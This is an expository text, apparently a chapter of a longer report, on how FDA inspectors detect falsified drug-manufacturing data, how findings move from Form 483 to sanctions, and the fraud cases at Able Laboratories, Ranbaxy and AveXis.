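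### How many records to check

Inspectors can't trace every number, so their chance of finding a false one depends on how many they check and how they choose them.

Suppose 2 percent of a plant's records are false in a way that an inspector would recognize. A random sample of 100 records has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of containing none of them, so the inspector has about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one. With 50 records the chance is 64 percent, and with 150 it is 95 percent. At 15 minutes per record, one inspector would need 25 hours, or about three working days, to trace a sample of 100.

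The 87 percent figure assumes that the inspector samples from a complete list of records and chooses the sample. A dishonest company will try to break both conditions. Suppose the plant has 10,000 records, 200 of them false, and leaves 150 of the false ones off the list. Only 50 of the remaining 9,850 are false, and the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 100 falls to about 40 percent. If the plant's managers choose the sample, they can bring 100 genuine records, and the chance is close to zero.

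The inspector also has to recognize the false records. If the inspector would notice only half of them, the effective rate is 1 percent and the chance of detection is 63 percent. A forgery that agrees with every other record may pass no matter how large the sample is.

Inspectors can partly test whether a plant's list of laboratory reports is complete by starting from a separate record. They might choose 20 runs from the instrument's log, or 20 deliveries from the warehouse, and ask for the matching reports. If the plant can't produce one, the list has a gap. This works better for finding hidden tests than sampling the reports, because a hidden test has no report.

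Inspectors can do better than random sampling if they have a good idea of where the problems are. PIC/S notes that a company has more incentive to falsify data if its materials often barely meet their specifications. Suppose 10 percent of results that only just passed are false. A sample of 30 such results has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false one. But a targeted sample covers only the frauds that inspectors have thought of, so it makes sense to check some randomly chosen results too.

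### The FDA's warning signs

The pre-approval program lists 12 possible indications of data integrity problems:

- alterations to original records, for example with correction fluid
- references to failed studies in patients or volunteers
- differences in color, shape or embossing between the reserve samples and the product in such a study
- manufacturing records that conflict with the application, for example about which equipment staff used
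- repeated tests of the same sample without a good reason
- batches left out of the stability program to avoid reporting failures
- reprocessing or process changes that the company did not justify or report
- manipulation of a vague test method, or of its data analysis, to get a pass
- backdated stability tests
- passing results for tests that nobody performed
- results from earlier batches used for a later one
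- a site that does not make the drug as the application describes

Some items on the list are clues an inspector can see directly, such as correction fluid. Others, such as inventing a result, are the fraud itself, which inspectors have to infer from clues like a missing entry in the instrument's log. The list is therefore more useful as a reminder of what to look for than as instructions for finding it.

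The clues also vary a lot in strength. Correction fluid on a cleaning record may mean only that someone misspelled a name. Identical charts for two batches, down to the random noise between the peaks, are much harder to explain innocently.

### Telling fraud from sloppy records

A record may be missing because of fraud, carelessness or a bad computer system. PIC/S distinguishes between deliberate falsification, failures due to bad practice, and opportunities for failure, where controls are missing but inspectors have no evidence that anyone took advantage. A shared login with no sign of tampering belongs in the last group.

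Inspectors usually have to infer intent from a pattern, such as mistakes that all help the company. Suppose an inspector finds 12 copying errors, and all 12 moved a result closer to passing. If each error had been equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. That does not quite prove fraud, because staff may recheck a number that fails and accept one that passes, which would leave mostly favorable errors in the file. But inspectors should at least find out how the laboratory handles passing and failing results.

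The amount of work a false record required can also help show whether it was deliberate. Anyone can forget to sign a page, but to backdate a test, an analyst may have had to reset a computer's clock, run the test and set the clock back again, which is hard to do by accident. Timing can help too, since a deletion two minutes after a failed result looks worse than one during a general clearing of old files, though neither is acceptable if the laboratory had to keep the data.

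The FDA tells inspectors who find discrepancies to identify the people involved and the actions, or failures to act, that contributed to them. If one analyst's records are false but five colleagues using the same instrument kept sound ones, that analyst may be the cause. If all six delete failed tests in the same way, someone probably taught them to or made it clear that failures were unwelcome. Inspectors would then want to know what the supervisors saw when they reviewed the records.

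PIC/S grades these problems partly by their effect on patients. Reporting a desired result when a product actually failed an important quality test is "critical," the most serious grade. Altering results that already passed to make a trend look better is "major," and so is a system in which staff write data on scraps of paper. A single person's manipulation of unimportant data can fall into the lowest grade. The guide also defines any fraud or falsification by a manufacturer as critical, which is not entirely consistent with these lower grades.

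The FDA requires companies to investigate suspected falsification fully, regardless of intent or who reported it, and to assess the effect on patients and on other data. This seems right, since a patient who takes a weak tablet is no better off if the laboratory lost the failed test result by accident. In a pre-approval inspection, the lead inspector must also state in the establishment inspection report whether the findings cast doubt on the reliability of the submitted data.

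## From Form 483 to sanctions

Inspectors who find deleted tests or an ignored failure write down what they found, but they cannot fine the company or stop its sales. Other FDA staff, who may never have seen the plant, decide what to do, and the company gets a chance to influence that decision.

### What inspectors put on the form

At the closing meeting, inspectors go through each observation on the Form 483 with the plant's management. The FDA instructs inspectors to list only significant conditions that they saw and that may break the law. They leave out anything whose importance is still unclear. They can raise other points orally and describe them in the establishment inspection report. A short list of observations therefore does not prove that a plant is good, and the FDA expects companies to look for related problems that inspectors did not list.

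The FDA decides whether a company broke the law after inspectors issue a Form 483, once it has considered their report, their evidence and the company's reply. The form itself is not a finding that the company broke the law, as the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf points out in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483*.

Inspectors normally begin an observation with a general failure, in words close to those of a regulation, and then give the instances they saw. In a 2025 investigation, the news organization ProPublica described an example from a 2022 inspection of a plant in Halol, India, owned by Sun Pharma, a large maker of generic drugs. The general failure was that managers had not properly investigated complaints, and the instances were a series of complaints about foreign material, specks, spots and stains in tablets.

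An observation is stronger when it cites specific instances. At the imagined tablet plant, where a repaired press may be chipping tablets, inspectors could write only that the plant does not adequately control changes to equipment. The company could reply with a revised procedure, and nobody at headquarters could tell how serious the problem was. A stronger observation would identify the press, the date in May when a mechanic fitted the new part, and the six batches with low yields. It would also say that the plant blamed operator error every time and that the quality unit had no record of assessing the repair. An official who never visited the plant could check these facts against copies of its records. The inspectors should not write that the new part chipped the tablets, because they only suspect it.

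### What inspectors cite most often

In fiscal 2025, inspectors made 2,837 drug citations under 316 different provisions, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade site's tally of FDA data. These were the most common:

| Fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Quality unit's procedures missing or not followed | 243 |
| Failures and discrepancies not thoroughly investigated | 164 |
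| Production procedures missing or inadequate | 162 |
| Laboratory controls not scientifically sound | 121 |
| Equipment not properly cleaned or maintained | 95 |
| Weak controls over computers and master records | 87 |

The fault at the top of the table drew 184 citations in fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*. That is 32 percent more than the year before, but the FDA also made 28 percent more routine and for-cause drug inspections. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 such inspections in fiscal 2025 and 972 the year before. Plants were therefore probably no worse than before at following their quality procedures.

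The data leave out forms that inspectors prepared by hand, according to FDA's *Inspection Observations*. The data also count every citation equally, so a plant that forgot to update one procedure and a plant whose quality unit ignored failed tests could each add one to the top row. Because none of these categories separates fraud from carelessness, the counts are little help in estimating how often inspectors find false records.

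Nearly four in five FDA drug inspections seem to end with a Form 483. The agency classified 22 percent of those in fiscal 2025 as "no action indicated," and inspectors usually issue no form in such cases, according to the trade publication PharmTech (2025). The remaining 78 percent only approximates the share with a form, because inspectors can deal with some faults in discussion.

### What the FDA wants in a reply

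A company does not have to answer a Form 483, but it must correct any violations either way. If it replies within 15 business days, the FDA plans to review the reply in detail before deciding on further action. The agency does not ordinarily delay a warning letter to review a later reply.

In March 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what a good reply contains (FDA, 2026). *Don't Just Say "We'll Fix It"* (Richardson, Snow and Walsh, 2026) quotes the agency's complaint that some companies left out relevant data, some sent "excessive amounts of data" and some failed to address the root cause. The draft is not binding, and the comment period ended in May.

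In a poor reply about the chipped tablets, the company would say it had replaced the part and retrained its mechanics, and would attach 400 pages of training records. The FDA wants the company to consider several possible causes, such as powder that was too dry or a press that operators ran too fast, and test each one. A company that tests only its first guess may collect evidence for it and miss the real cause. The FDA also suggests asking why the quality unit hadn't found the problem before the inspectors did. At this plant, it might be because mechanics never had to report a change of supplier.

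That answer determines the scope of the investigation. If mechanics did not have to report new parts, the same thing could have happened on any machine in the plant. The FDA gives a similar example in which inspectors cite one badly cleaned piece of equipment, and interviews show that staff clean other equipment the same way. The company should then examine all that equipment and every drug made on it.

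The FDA also asks the company to assess the risk from drugs it has already shipped that have not expired, and the company may have to recall them. Six batches with a 94 percent yield contain about 11.3 million tablets, and patients may still have some of them.

The agency asks for evidence of correction in the form of documents, data, pictures or video, along with a plan for checking that the correction worked. Routine sampling and testing are not enough for that check. If the correction fails, the company should reopen its investigation.

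An executive who controls the money for the promised fixes should sign the reply to a Form 483. In the past, the site's head of quality or the plant manager usually signed it, according to the consultant Peter Calcott in *FDA Explains How To Respond To Form 483 Observations*. A quality manager can promise a new air-handling system but may not be able to pay for it.

Three weeks is too short to investigate a complicated problem thoroughly, so the FDA accepts a plan with dates, followed by progress reports. Calcott advises companies to allow themselves plenty of time and then meet the deadlines. The arrangement is sensible, but the agency may have to judge a company largely on promises that it may not check until the next inspection. If the observations concern false data, the FDA recommends hiring an outside consultant, whom the company chooses and pays.

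A company can also dispute an observation by sending scientific data and explaining which facts it contests. Calcott has seen companies do this successfully several times, but writes that the vast majority of observations need some correction and that some observations lead to a warning letter however good the reply is.

### How the FDA classifies a visit

While the company writes its reply, the inspectors write the establishment inspection report. If the findings may justify a warning letter or a formal meeting, the FDA provisionally classifies the plant as "potential official action indicated." It then evaluates the reply and assigns one of the three final classifications.

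The report can come too late for a decision on a new drug. Under the 2026 pre-approval program, if inspectors are unlikely to finish before the application's decision date, the drug center uses whatever information the FDA has about the visit.

The fiscal 2025 results for routine and for-cause inspections, including 61 by trusted foreign regulators, were:

| Location | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
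|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 702 | 23.5% | 54.8% | 21.6% |
| India | 207 | 22.2% | 59.9% | 17.9% |
| China | 163 | 27.6% | 64.4% | 8.0% |
| Europe | 103 | 9.7% | 79.6% | 10.7% |
| Everywhere | 1,309 | 22% | 60% | 18% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the FDA's May 2025 statement that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. For drug plants that year, official action was more common at home. The combined rate for all foreign plants works out to about 13 percent.

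This does not show that American plants are worse. The FDA's inspections in the United States rose from 432 to 702 in a year, while its foreign total hardly changed, so it may have inspected a different mix of American plants. It also still announced most of its visits in China, where the rate of official action was lowest.

### Warning letters and import alerts

A warning letter is a public statement that the company has violated the law. The FDA normally asks for a reply within 15 working days. The letter does not stop the company from selling its drugs, but customers can read it, and the agency can cite it in any later court case.

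*Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counts 303 letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal 2025, up from 190. Only 135 of the 303 followed an inspection, and 16 of those went to people who run or sponsor clinical trials. Most of the letters that didn't follow an inspection concerned websites, labels and advertising, so the increase was mostly not a crackdown on factories.

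Letters to factories may not have increased much. The FDA sent 105 quality-related letters to human drug plants in fiscal 2024, RAPS reported. For fiscal 2025, Eglovitch reports that Jill Furman, the drug center's compliance director, said manufacturing violations accounted for 35 percent of the center's letters. Even if the center had sent all 303, 35 percent would be only 106.

About 236 inspections ended in "official action indicated" in fiscal 2025, and perhaps half of these serious results led to a warning letter. The estimate is rough because the FDA may send a letter in the following fiscal year, or may meet with the company or issue an import alert instead.

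An import alert is a much harsher penalty for a foreign plant, because border staff can detain its products until the company fixes the plant. Furman said the FDA issued 126 import alerts in fiscal 2025, significantly more than the year before.

### Withheld approvals and the courts

The FDA can also refuse to approve new drugs from a plant. It analyzed nearly 10,000 submissions from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required a plant assessment. These were new applications and proposed changes to approved drugs. By May 2026, it had declined to approve 28 percent of them in their current form. Plant problems contributed to refusals for 12 percent of all the submissions, or roughly 1,200.

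More than half of those 1,200 or so named a plant that already had official or potential official action status. The companies could have avoided many of these refusals by choosing a plant in good standing. Even if no warning letter follows, a bad classification can hold up every new product that depends on the plant.

The penalty applies to the plant, however, and a company with a bad record can still win approvals. ProPublica found that the FDA had granted Sun more than 250 generic approvals since the late 2000s, when the company began accumulating violations. William Hubbard, a former deputy commissioner, said a rational system would have stopped approving its drugs. Janet Woodcock, who led the drug center for most of that time, said the agency feared lawsuits from companies it blocked because of past behavior. The FDA says it does consider a company's history.

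If a company does not correct serious violations, the government can go to court. In 2009, federal marshals seized drugs from a Detroit plant that Sun had acquired, where metal scrapings had contaminated a diabetes drug. The company eventually closed the plant.

A consent decree is a court order whose terms the company negotiates with the government, usually to avoid a trial. It may bar a plant from shipping drugs until an independent expert certifies that the plant complies and the FDA agrees. If the company violates the decree, the judge can hold it in contempt of court. A decree gives the FDA much more control than a warning letter does, but getting one takes lawyers and time, and it works best against companies with people or property in the United States.

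### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA created the Application Integrity Policy in response to the generic drug scandal. Under the policy, the FDA stops reviewing a company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. The FDA can invoke the policy when a pattern of wrongful acts, or a material false statement, raises a significant question about the data. It applied the policy to a Ranbaxy plant in 2009.

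For the FDA to resume normal review, the company must cooperate with investigators and identify everyone who may have taken part in the wrongdoing. It must remove those people from authority over matters the FDA regulates, search its applications for false data with help from outside experts, and commit in writing to a plan to correct the problems. The FDA can then inspect to see whether that search was credible.

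The policy puts the burden of proof on the company. Normally, a reviewer who doubts a stability result has to find out what is wrong with it. But suppose inspectors prove that the imagined tablet plant invented results in 3 of its 20 pending applications. They may never learn how many of the other 17 contain false results, and it makes little sense for reviewers to spend months studying data that may be made up. Under the policy, the FDA can set all 20 aside while the company pays for the checking. The policy is less useful for drugs already on sale, because halting review does not remove them from pharmacies.

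### Softened findings and repeated ones

The inspectors' view of a plant is not final. FDA's *Inspection Classification Definitions* says that a classification may change during the agency's review. Allowing changes makes sense because headquarters staff see cases from many plants and can treat similar ones alike, and because a company may prove that an inspector misunderstood a test.

But senior officials also have to keep drugs in supply, so they have a reason to prefer a milder result. According to ProPublica, Woodcock raised the status of the drug center's shortage team in 2010 by having it report directly to her deputy. The team then gave its views whenever compliance staff moved to penalize a manufacturer after a bad inspection. A former compliance employee recalled arguing repeatedly for a total import ban on one foreign plant, but the FDA exempted a product that the employee would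 not have used.

That dispute was about a penalty, not a classification, and it does not show how often headquarters softens what inspectors recommend. Outsiders can't easily find out how often this happens because the FDA's public database contains only final classifications. The agency could publish the inspectors' initial recommendations alongside them, which would let anyone see how often the two differ and whether plants that make scarce drugs get more lenient treatment.

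Repeated violations are easier to document. Inspectors reported a series of violations at Sun's Halol plant in 2018 and 2019. The company had received more than 700 complaints about what looked like crystals or spider webs in an injectable drug. In 2020, Sun's founder assured FDA staff on a conference call that the plant made high-quality products, according to an official who took part. In 2022, inspectors came unannounced and found what appeared to be metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where staff made sterile drugs. The FDA then put the plant on import alert. Inspectors still found problems on another surprise visit in June 2025.

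A company in this position has probably fixed the faults listed on each form but not their causes. This is why the 2026 draft guidance tells companies to compare new observations with those from earlier inspections. The FDA should arguably trust a company's promises less each time similar faults return.

### What the public can see

The FDA often publishes inspection findings late, if at all. According to FDA's *Inspections*, the notes to its public database, the agency posts results only after it has settled every classification from a visit. It may hold back records while it prepares to act against the company, so that disclosure does not interfere. This concern is reasonable in a fraud investigation, but it means the worst findings may take the longest to appear. The database also leaves out pre-approval inspections.

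The agency posts only some Form 483s. Before posting them, staff black out trade secrets and confidential business information, which federal law protects, and this sometimes includes the name of the drug. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding a formula or a customer's name, but a pharmacist who reads that a plant shipped contaminated vials cannot do much without knowing what was in them.

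### Exemptions from import alerts

When the FDA put the Halol plant on import alert, it let the plant keep sending more than a dozen of its drugs to the United States. ProPublica found that since 2013 the agency had given such exemptions to more than 20 foreign plants, nearly all in India, for at least 150 drugs or ingredients. The FDA told ProPublica that it kept no comprehensive list, so the reporters reconstructed one from hundreds of old import alerts, many of them saved by the Internet Archive.

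The FDA grants these exemptions because patients may be worse off with no drug than with one from a bad plant. In 2010, more than 200 important medicines were in short supply, and enforcement against foreign plants had made the problem worse. The 2023 shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin showed that the risk remains. Woodcock called the exemptions "a practical approach" and said the alternative might have been a manufacturer the agency knew nothing about.

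The agency says it also required companies to do extra quality checks before shipping exempted drugs, in some cases with tests at an independent laboratory and outside consultants to verify the results. A former official who worked on the exemptions thought these measures left only a tiny chance that a drug would be unsafe or ineffective.

Current and former inspectors told ProPublica that the safeguards depend too much on companies the FDA had banned partly for unreliable test results. Extra testing also can't make up for a badly run plant. A test of 20 vials, like the sample of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, will usually miss a rare defect, such as metal particles in one vial in 1,000, though it would almost certainly detect that every vial in a batch was much too weak. So testing is a fairly good check on the dose in an exempted tablet but a poor check for occasional contamination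 in an injection.

The FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself. It told ProPublica that it tests drugs according to risk but would not say which ones it had tested or what it found. Woodcock said testing was expensive and budgets were tight, though she agreed that regular tests would have increased confidence. The European Union requires quality checks within its borders for drugs from India and China.

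It is unclear whether the exempted drugs harmed anyone. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three plants, including reports of about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused these, since people who take medicines are often already sick, and the FDA also receives complaints about other manufacturers' versions of the same drugs. A better test would compare complaints per prescription for each exempted drug and its competitors. Woodcock and others said the agency did not actively look for patterns of harm among the exempted drugs.

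The exemptions seem defensible if no other plant can make enough of an essential drug and the FDA ends them when supply recovers. It has done so for some drugs, but two and a half years after the Halol ban, five of that plant's drugs were still exempt.

The secrecy is much harder to justify. A 2012 law requires the FDA to report to Congress every year on how it deals with shortages, but ProPublica reported that the agency first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in a single footnote. Woodcock said that the agency believed the drugs were safe and saw no need to tell the public, and that the news would have caused "some kind of frenzy." Some patients might have stopped taking drugs they needed. But the FDA could still have told hospitals and pharmacists, who could have watched for problems and saved other manufacturers' versions for the patients at greatest risk.

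## Frauds that inspections missed until insiders spoke: Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and AveXis

The FDA can punish only the violations it knows about. Its checks missed false test data at Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and AveXis, and people inside the companies reported the problem.

### Able Laboratories

Able was a New Jersey company that made generic drugs. It told the FDA that its batches met their specifications, but its laboratory was replacing failed test results with passing ones. In a criminal case against one employee, the Department of Justice said the conspiracy ran from about 1999 to May 2005.

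The printouts that inspectors read on their seven pre-approval visits matched the company's figures, because staff had kept the runs that passed. Inspectors had still found problems at Able. Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc.*, a vendor's list of inspection records, includes a Form 483 from February 2005, about ten weeks before the visit that exposed the fraud.

According to McDowall, a whistle-blower in the quality control laboratory told the local FDA office what was happening, and inspectors arrived the next day. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products* gives the company's account, in which Able notified the FDA and began an internal review after several recalls earlier in the year. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear how much the FDA learned from the whistle-blower and how much from the company.

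Four inspectors worked at the plant on 29 days between May 2 and July 1, 2005. They searched the laboratory's electronic files, with help from the audit trail in its chromatography software, and found failing results that nobody had reported. These examples come from their Form 483, FDA (2005):

| Drug | What the laboratory measured | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, for high blood pressure | How much of the drug in one tablet dissolved | 30.9% | 102.8% |
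| Nitroglycerin, for chest pain | Dose, as a share of the label | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, for pain | Propoxyphene at one spot in the blender, as a share of the target | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Prochlorperazine, for nausea | Unknown impurities (limit 0.2%) | 0.56% | 0.14% |

Staff retested samples, swapped vials and changed the settings that the software used to measure peaks. In one case an analyst changed the recorded weight of a sample until the result passed. This works because the laboratory calculates the dose relative to the recorded weight. If 200 milligrams of powder should contain 50 milligrams of active ingredient but the instrument finds only 45, the result is 90 percent. Recording the weight as 180 milligrams lowers the expected amount to 45 and raises the result to 100 percent.

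For another batch, staff cut and pasted the headings on printed charts to make the runs appear to be in sequence. This could fool a reviewer who read only the printouts, but the electronic files still held the original results.

The false data also helped Able get rid of a test that had been finding real problems. In March 2004 the company asked the FDA for permission to stop checking whether workers had blended the painkiller evenly. It left out failing results from 12 batches, including the one with more than twice the intended amount of propoxyphene at one spot. The FDA agreed in September.

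The inspectors had physical evidence too. A batch record from 2001 gave the wrong range for tablet thickness, and someone had corrected it by hand. On one data sheet, the measurements of 60 tablets fit the wrong range. In June 2005, tablets that the company had kept from the same batch were found to fit the corrected range. Whoever filled in the data sheet had probably written numbers to fit the expected range instead of measuring the tablets.

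On the Form 483, the inspectors described "erroneous data," poor training and weak oversight. Prosecutors later established intent. The Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six managers had pleaded guilty by August 2007, all from quality control, the department responsible for catching bad batches. The managers described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company," that included forging laboratory notebooks.

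They had strong incentives. McDowall writes that senior managers expected every batch to meet its specifications and would fire staff if one did not. FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), an order banning a former Able officer from parts of the drug industry, describes a scheme to increase sales and profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, accused Shah of insider trading, alleging that he had sold Able shares while he knew that the laboratory was hiding problems from the FDA (SEC, 2007).

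Able stopped production, recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs and withdrew at least five approved applications. Its share price fell 75 percent in one day, and it declared bankruptcy in July 2005, according to the SEC. The company proposed a consent decree that would have let it relaunch the withdrawn drugs without new applications. FDAnews' *Able will sell assets in wake of proposal rejection* reports that the FDA refused and that Able then decided to sell its assets.

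The case led the FDA to add the data integrity audit when it rewrote its pre-approval program in May 2010. Inspectors needed training and companies needed time to prepare, so the new version took full effect only in May 2012, seven years after the Able inspection. McDowall reports that laboratories have since received more citations and warning letters about data integrity. Inspectors were now looking for fraud in the right place, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that fraud became more common.

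### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy made generic drugs for the American market at several Indian plants, including Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It told the FDA that it had tested its drugs at set intervals to check that they kept their strength in storage. When the company pleaded guilty in 2013, it admitted that the test dates it had reported for some antibiotics were false. Staff had run some tests weeks or months later than reported, and others within a few days of each other instead of months apart. If a laboratory runs its three-, six- and nine-month tests on the same afternoon, the results will be nearly identical, and the drug will seem to keep its strength even if it weakens with age.

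In 2004, Rajinder Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur, an executive who worked under him at Ranbaxy, to find out how well the company could support the data it had given regulators. The journalist Katherine Eban has reported that Thakur's team found false or missing data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. Kumar took the findings to the company's directors and resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in 2005 and contacted the FDA that August.

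Inspectors normally see one plant at a time and have to guess whether a false record there reflects the company's general practice. Thakur could point the FDA to a pattern across products and countries. But his evidence was a summary made inside the company, so the FDA still needed to see the plants' own records.

Inspectors visited both plants in early 2006. Business Standard reported that Ranbaxy later acknowledged the findings of inspections at Dewas in 2006 and 2008. Its test records were incomplete and its stability testing program was inadequate, according to a law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*. The company had kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after it failed a stability test.

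Ranbaxy was still misleading the FDA after inspectors had started asking questions. IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* reports that the company admitted making false statements about stability tests in 2006 and 2007.

The FDA put both plants on import alert in September 2008. The action affected more than 30 drugs, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*. In early 2009 the agency applied its Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib. It halted its review of applications, according to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013). A consent decree followed in 2012.

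On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to three felony counts under drug law and four of making false statements to the FDA, Business Standard reports. The company agreed to pay $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The head of the FDA's criminal investigations office said that some lots from Paonta Sahib were defective in strength, purity or quality, IndustryWeek reports.

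| Event | Date | Time since Thakur's tip |
|---|---|---|
| First inspections after the tip | February 2006 | 6 months |
| Import alert on both plants | September 2008 | 3 years |
| Application Integrity Policy | February 2009 | 3½ years |
| Consent decree | January 2012 | Nearly 6½ years |
| Guilty plea and settlement | May 2013 | 7¾ years |

Most of the delay came after inspectors had been inside the plants. The criminal case was understandably slow, because prosecutors needed evidence of false statements that would stand up in court. The delay in the import alert is harder to explain, because the FDA can detain drugs over CGMP violations without proving that anyone lied. For two and a half years after the first inspections, the plants could keep shipping drugs that were already approved.

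When Ranbaxy settled, its parent company stressed that the conduct was several years old and that current managers had cooperated fully, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Eight months later, FDA inspectors made their surprise Sunday visit to the company's Toansa plant and caught workers backdating forms. The FDA also found that staff there had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, and had not reported or investigated the failures.

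The agency barred Toansa's products from the American market on January 23, 2014, 12 days after the inspection ended. It could act that quickly because the 2012 consent decree let it extend restrictions to other Ranbaxy plants. The Toansa case suggests that a large fine and new managers had not changed how people worked in every part of the company, and that the long delay after Thakur's tip was not inevitable just because the plants were in India.

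### AveXis

AveXis, which the Swiss drug company Novartis bought in 2018, developed Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. More than 90 percent of untreated infants with the most common severe form die or need permanent ventilation by age two. Zolgensma cost $2.1 million when the FDA approved it on May 24, 2019.

Five weeks after the approval, AveXis told the FDA that the application contained manipulated data. The data came from a test of each batch's potency (how strongly it worked), which the company had used from about March 2017 to June 2018. AveXis (2019), the company's reply to its Form 483, describes the method. Staff gave the therapy to mice with a version of the disease that, untreated, kills them about 15 days after birth. They wrote each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage, copied it to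 a data sheet, and compared the group's median survival with that of mice given a reference batch.

A small change can matter in a test like this. If five mice live for 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 days, the median is 24. Changing the 24 to 27 raises the median to 26 and makes the batch look stronger.

The FDA's reviewers had noticed that results from this test varied a lot and had asked for a more reliable replacement, which AveXis developed. They had not detected any manipulation. In August 2018, before AveXis applied for approval, its own staff found survival times that did not match the actual values. Most were wrong by one day, which the staff blamed on unclear instructions about whether to count the day of birth. Four were wrong by 2 to 19 days, and the company's report of that investigation contained no sign that anyone had looked into why.

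On March 14, 2019, an employee alleged that two senior executives had altered data from the test or told others to do so. AveXis interviewed the employee on March 26, told Novartis two days later and then hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators compared the cage cards with the data sheets and found discrepancies that the executives could not credibly explain. AveXis put both on leave on May 3 and fired them in August. Both executives denied the allegations.

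AveXis told the FDA on June 28, 106 days after the allegation and 35 days after the approval. It said the investigation was complex and had at first been kept secret from the two executives so that they could not interfere with the evidence. The need for secrecy justified not announcing the investigation inside the company, but the FDA could have kept it secret too. By May 8 the executives had been on leave for five days and AveXis had judged the allegations credible, but it let the approval go ahead 16 days later without telling the FDA.

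The company had a lot to gain from approval on schedule. Wilson Bryan, who headed the FDA office responsible for gene therapies, wrote that the agency would have missed its May 31 target date if it had known about the data manipulation, although he believed it would eventually have approved the treatment. *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019) also reports that Novartis's chief executive, Vasant Narasimhan, denied that the application had affected when the company told regulators.

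#### What the inspectors added

Two inspectors visited the San Diego laboratory from July 24 to August 2. AveXis had already established the manipulation from its own records, so the inspectors mainly checked whether its investigation had gone far enough. They found no written explanation of why the company had waited until May 15 to open a formal quality report, and no record of a plan to audit all the other data that might be affected.

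The inspectors also found that neither of the two batches the laboratory had used as reference standards had met all the requirements in its original test. A rounding error had made one batch's invalid test look valid, and the other batch fell short once the company removed unreliable data from the calculation. This mattered because the laboratory judged the strength of other batches by comparing them with the standards.

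Other findings concerned current practice. Staff weighed mice on a balance with no audit trail and copied the weights into a logbook by hand, although the balance could print them. Employees who tested commercial batches reported to a research manager instead of the quality unit. These practices would have made manipulation easier to hide, though they don't prove that there was more of it.

#### Why Zolgensma stayed on sale

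FDA said in its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* that its concerns were limited to a small part of the product testing data, and that the human trial results still supported the treatment. AveXis had never used the old mouse test to release commercial batches. When it retested the affected batches with the newer method, all passed. Three of the four batches under investigation had expired or been used up, and the company put what remained of the fourth on hold.

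The manipulated data still mattered. AveXis described the test as a small part of its testing and argued that nobody would have drawn clinical conclusions from such variable results. Bryan called it "critical" for comparing two versions of the therapy. Children in the first trial had received one version, and children in the later Phase 3 trial had received the other. If the comparison was unreliable, success in the first trial was weaker evidence for the later version. But *Questions Pile up for Novartis as Senators Call on FDA to Take Action* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Bryan did not think the manipulation affected the interpretation of the Phase 3 trial.

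Keeping the treatment on sale was probably right, given how deadly the disease is, but that did not settle whether to punish the late disclosure. The FDA had warned of possible civil or criminal penalties, but in March 2020 it classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated" and took no regulatory action. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, suggests that other companies might conclude that they can wait until after approval to report false data. The concern seems justified, because AveXis was investigated and lost two executives but kept an approval that an earlier report would have delayed.

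### What the insiders contributed

In these cases, insiders raised suspicions that original records at the companies' sites then proved. Investigators can also learn from a good tip where to look. The AveXis employee identified a particular test and two executives, but the first phase of the company's investigation still took more than 2,000 hours. Two FDA inspectors working eight-hour days would have spent about 128 hours at the laboratory over the eight weekdays of their visit. In that time they could hardly have repeated the company's investigation, let alone searched every other test in the application as carefully.

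The tips would have been much less useful if the original records had not survived. Able's staff had left failing results in the electronic files, and AveXis still had the cage cards. Without the cards, investigators at AveXis would have had to weigh one employee's word against the denials of two company founders. Original records also protect people from false accusations by insiders who are mistaken or have a grudge.

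It also mattered whom the insider told. By McDowall's account, Able's whistle-blower went to the FDA and inspectors came the next day. The AveXis employee's allegation went to senior managers, who then controlled when the FDA would find out. Reporting internally is often reasonable and may be the quickest way to protect patients if managers are honest, but it leaves the decision to tell the regulator with people who may lose money by doing so.

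Insiders take considerable risks when they expose hidden batch failures, especially at a company that fires people over failed batches. Thakur received about $48.6 million from the settlement, but he waited almost eight years for it. Eban (2013) reports in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* that his lawsuit stayed under seal until the day of the guilty plea. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers. The law is less help to an insider whose company has not yet sold anything to a government program.

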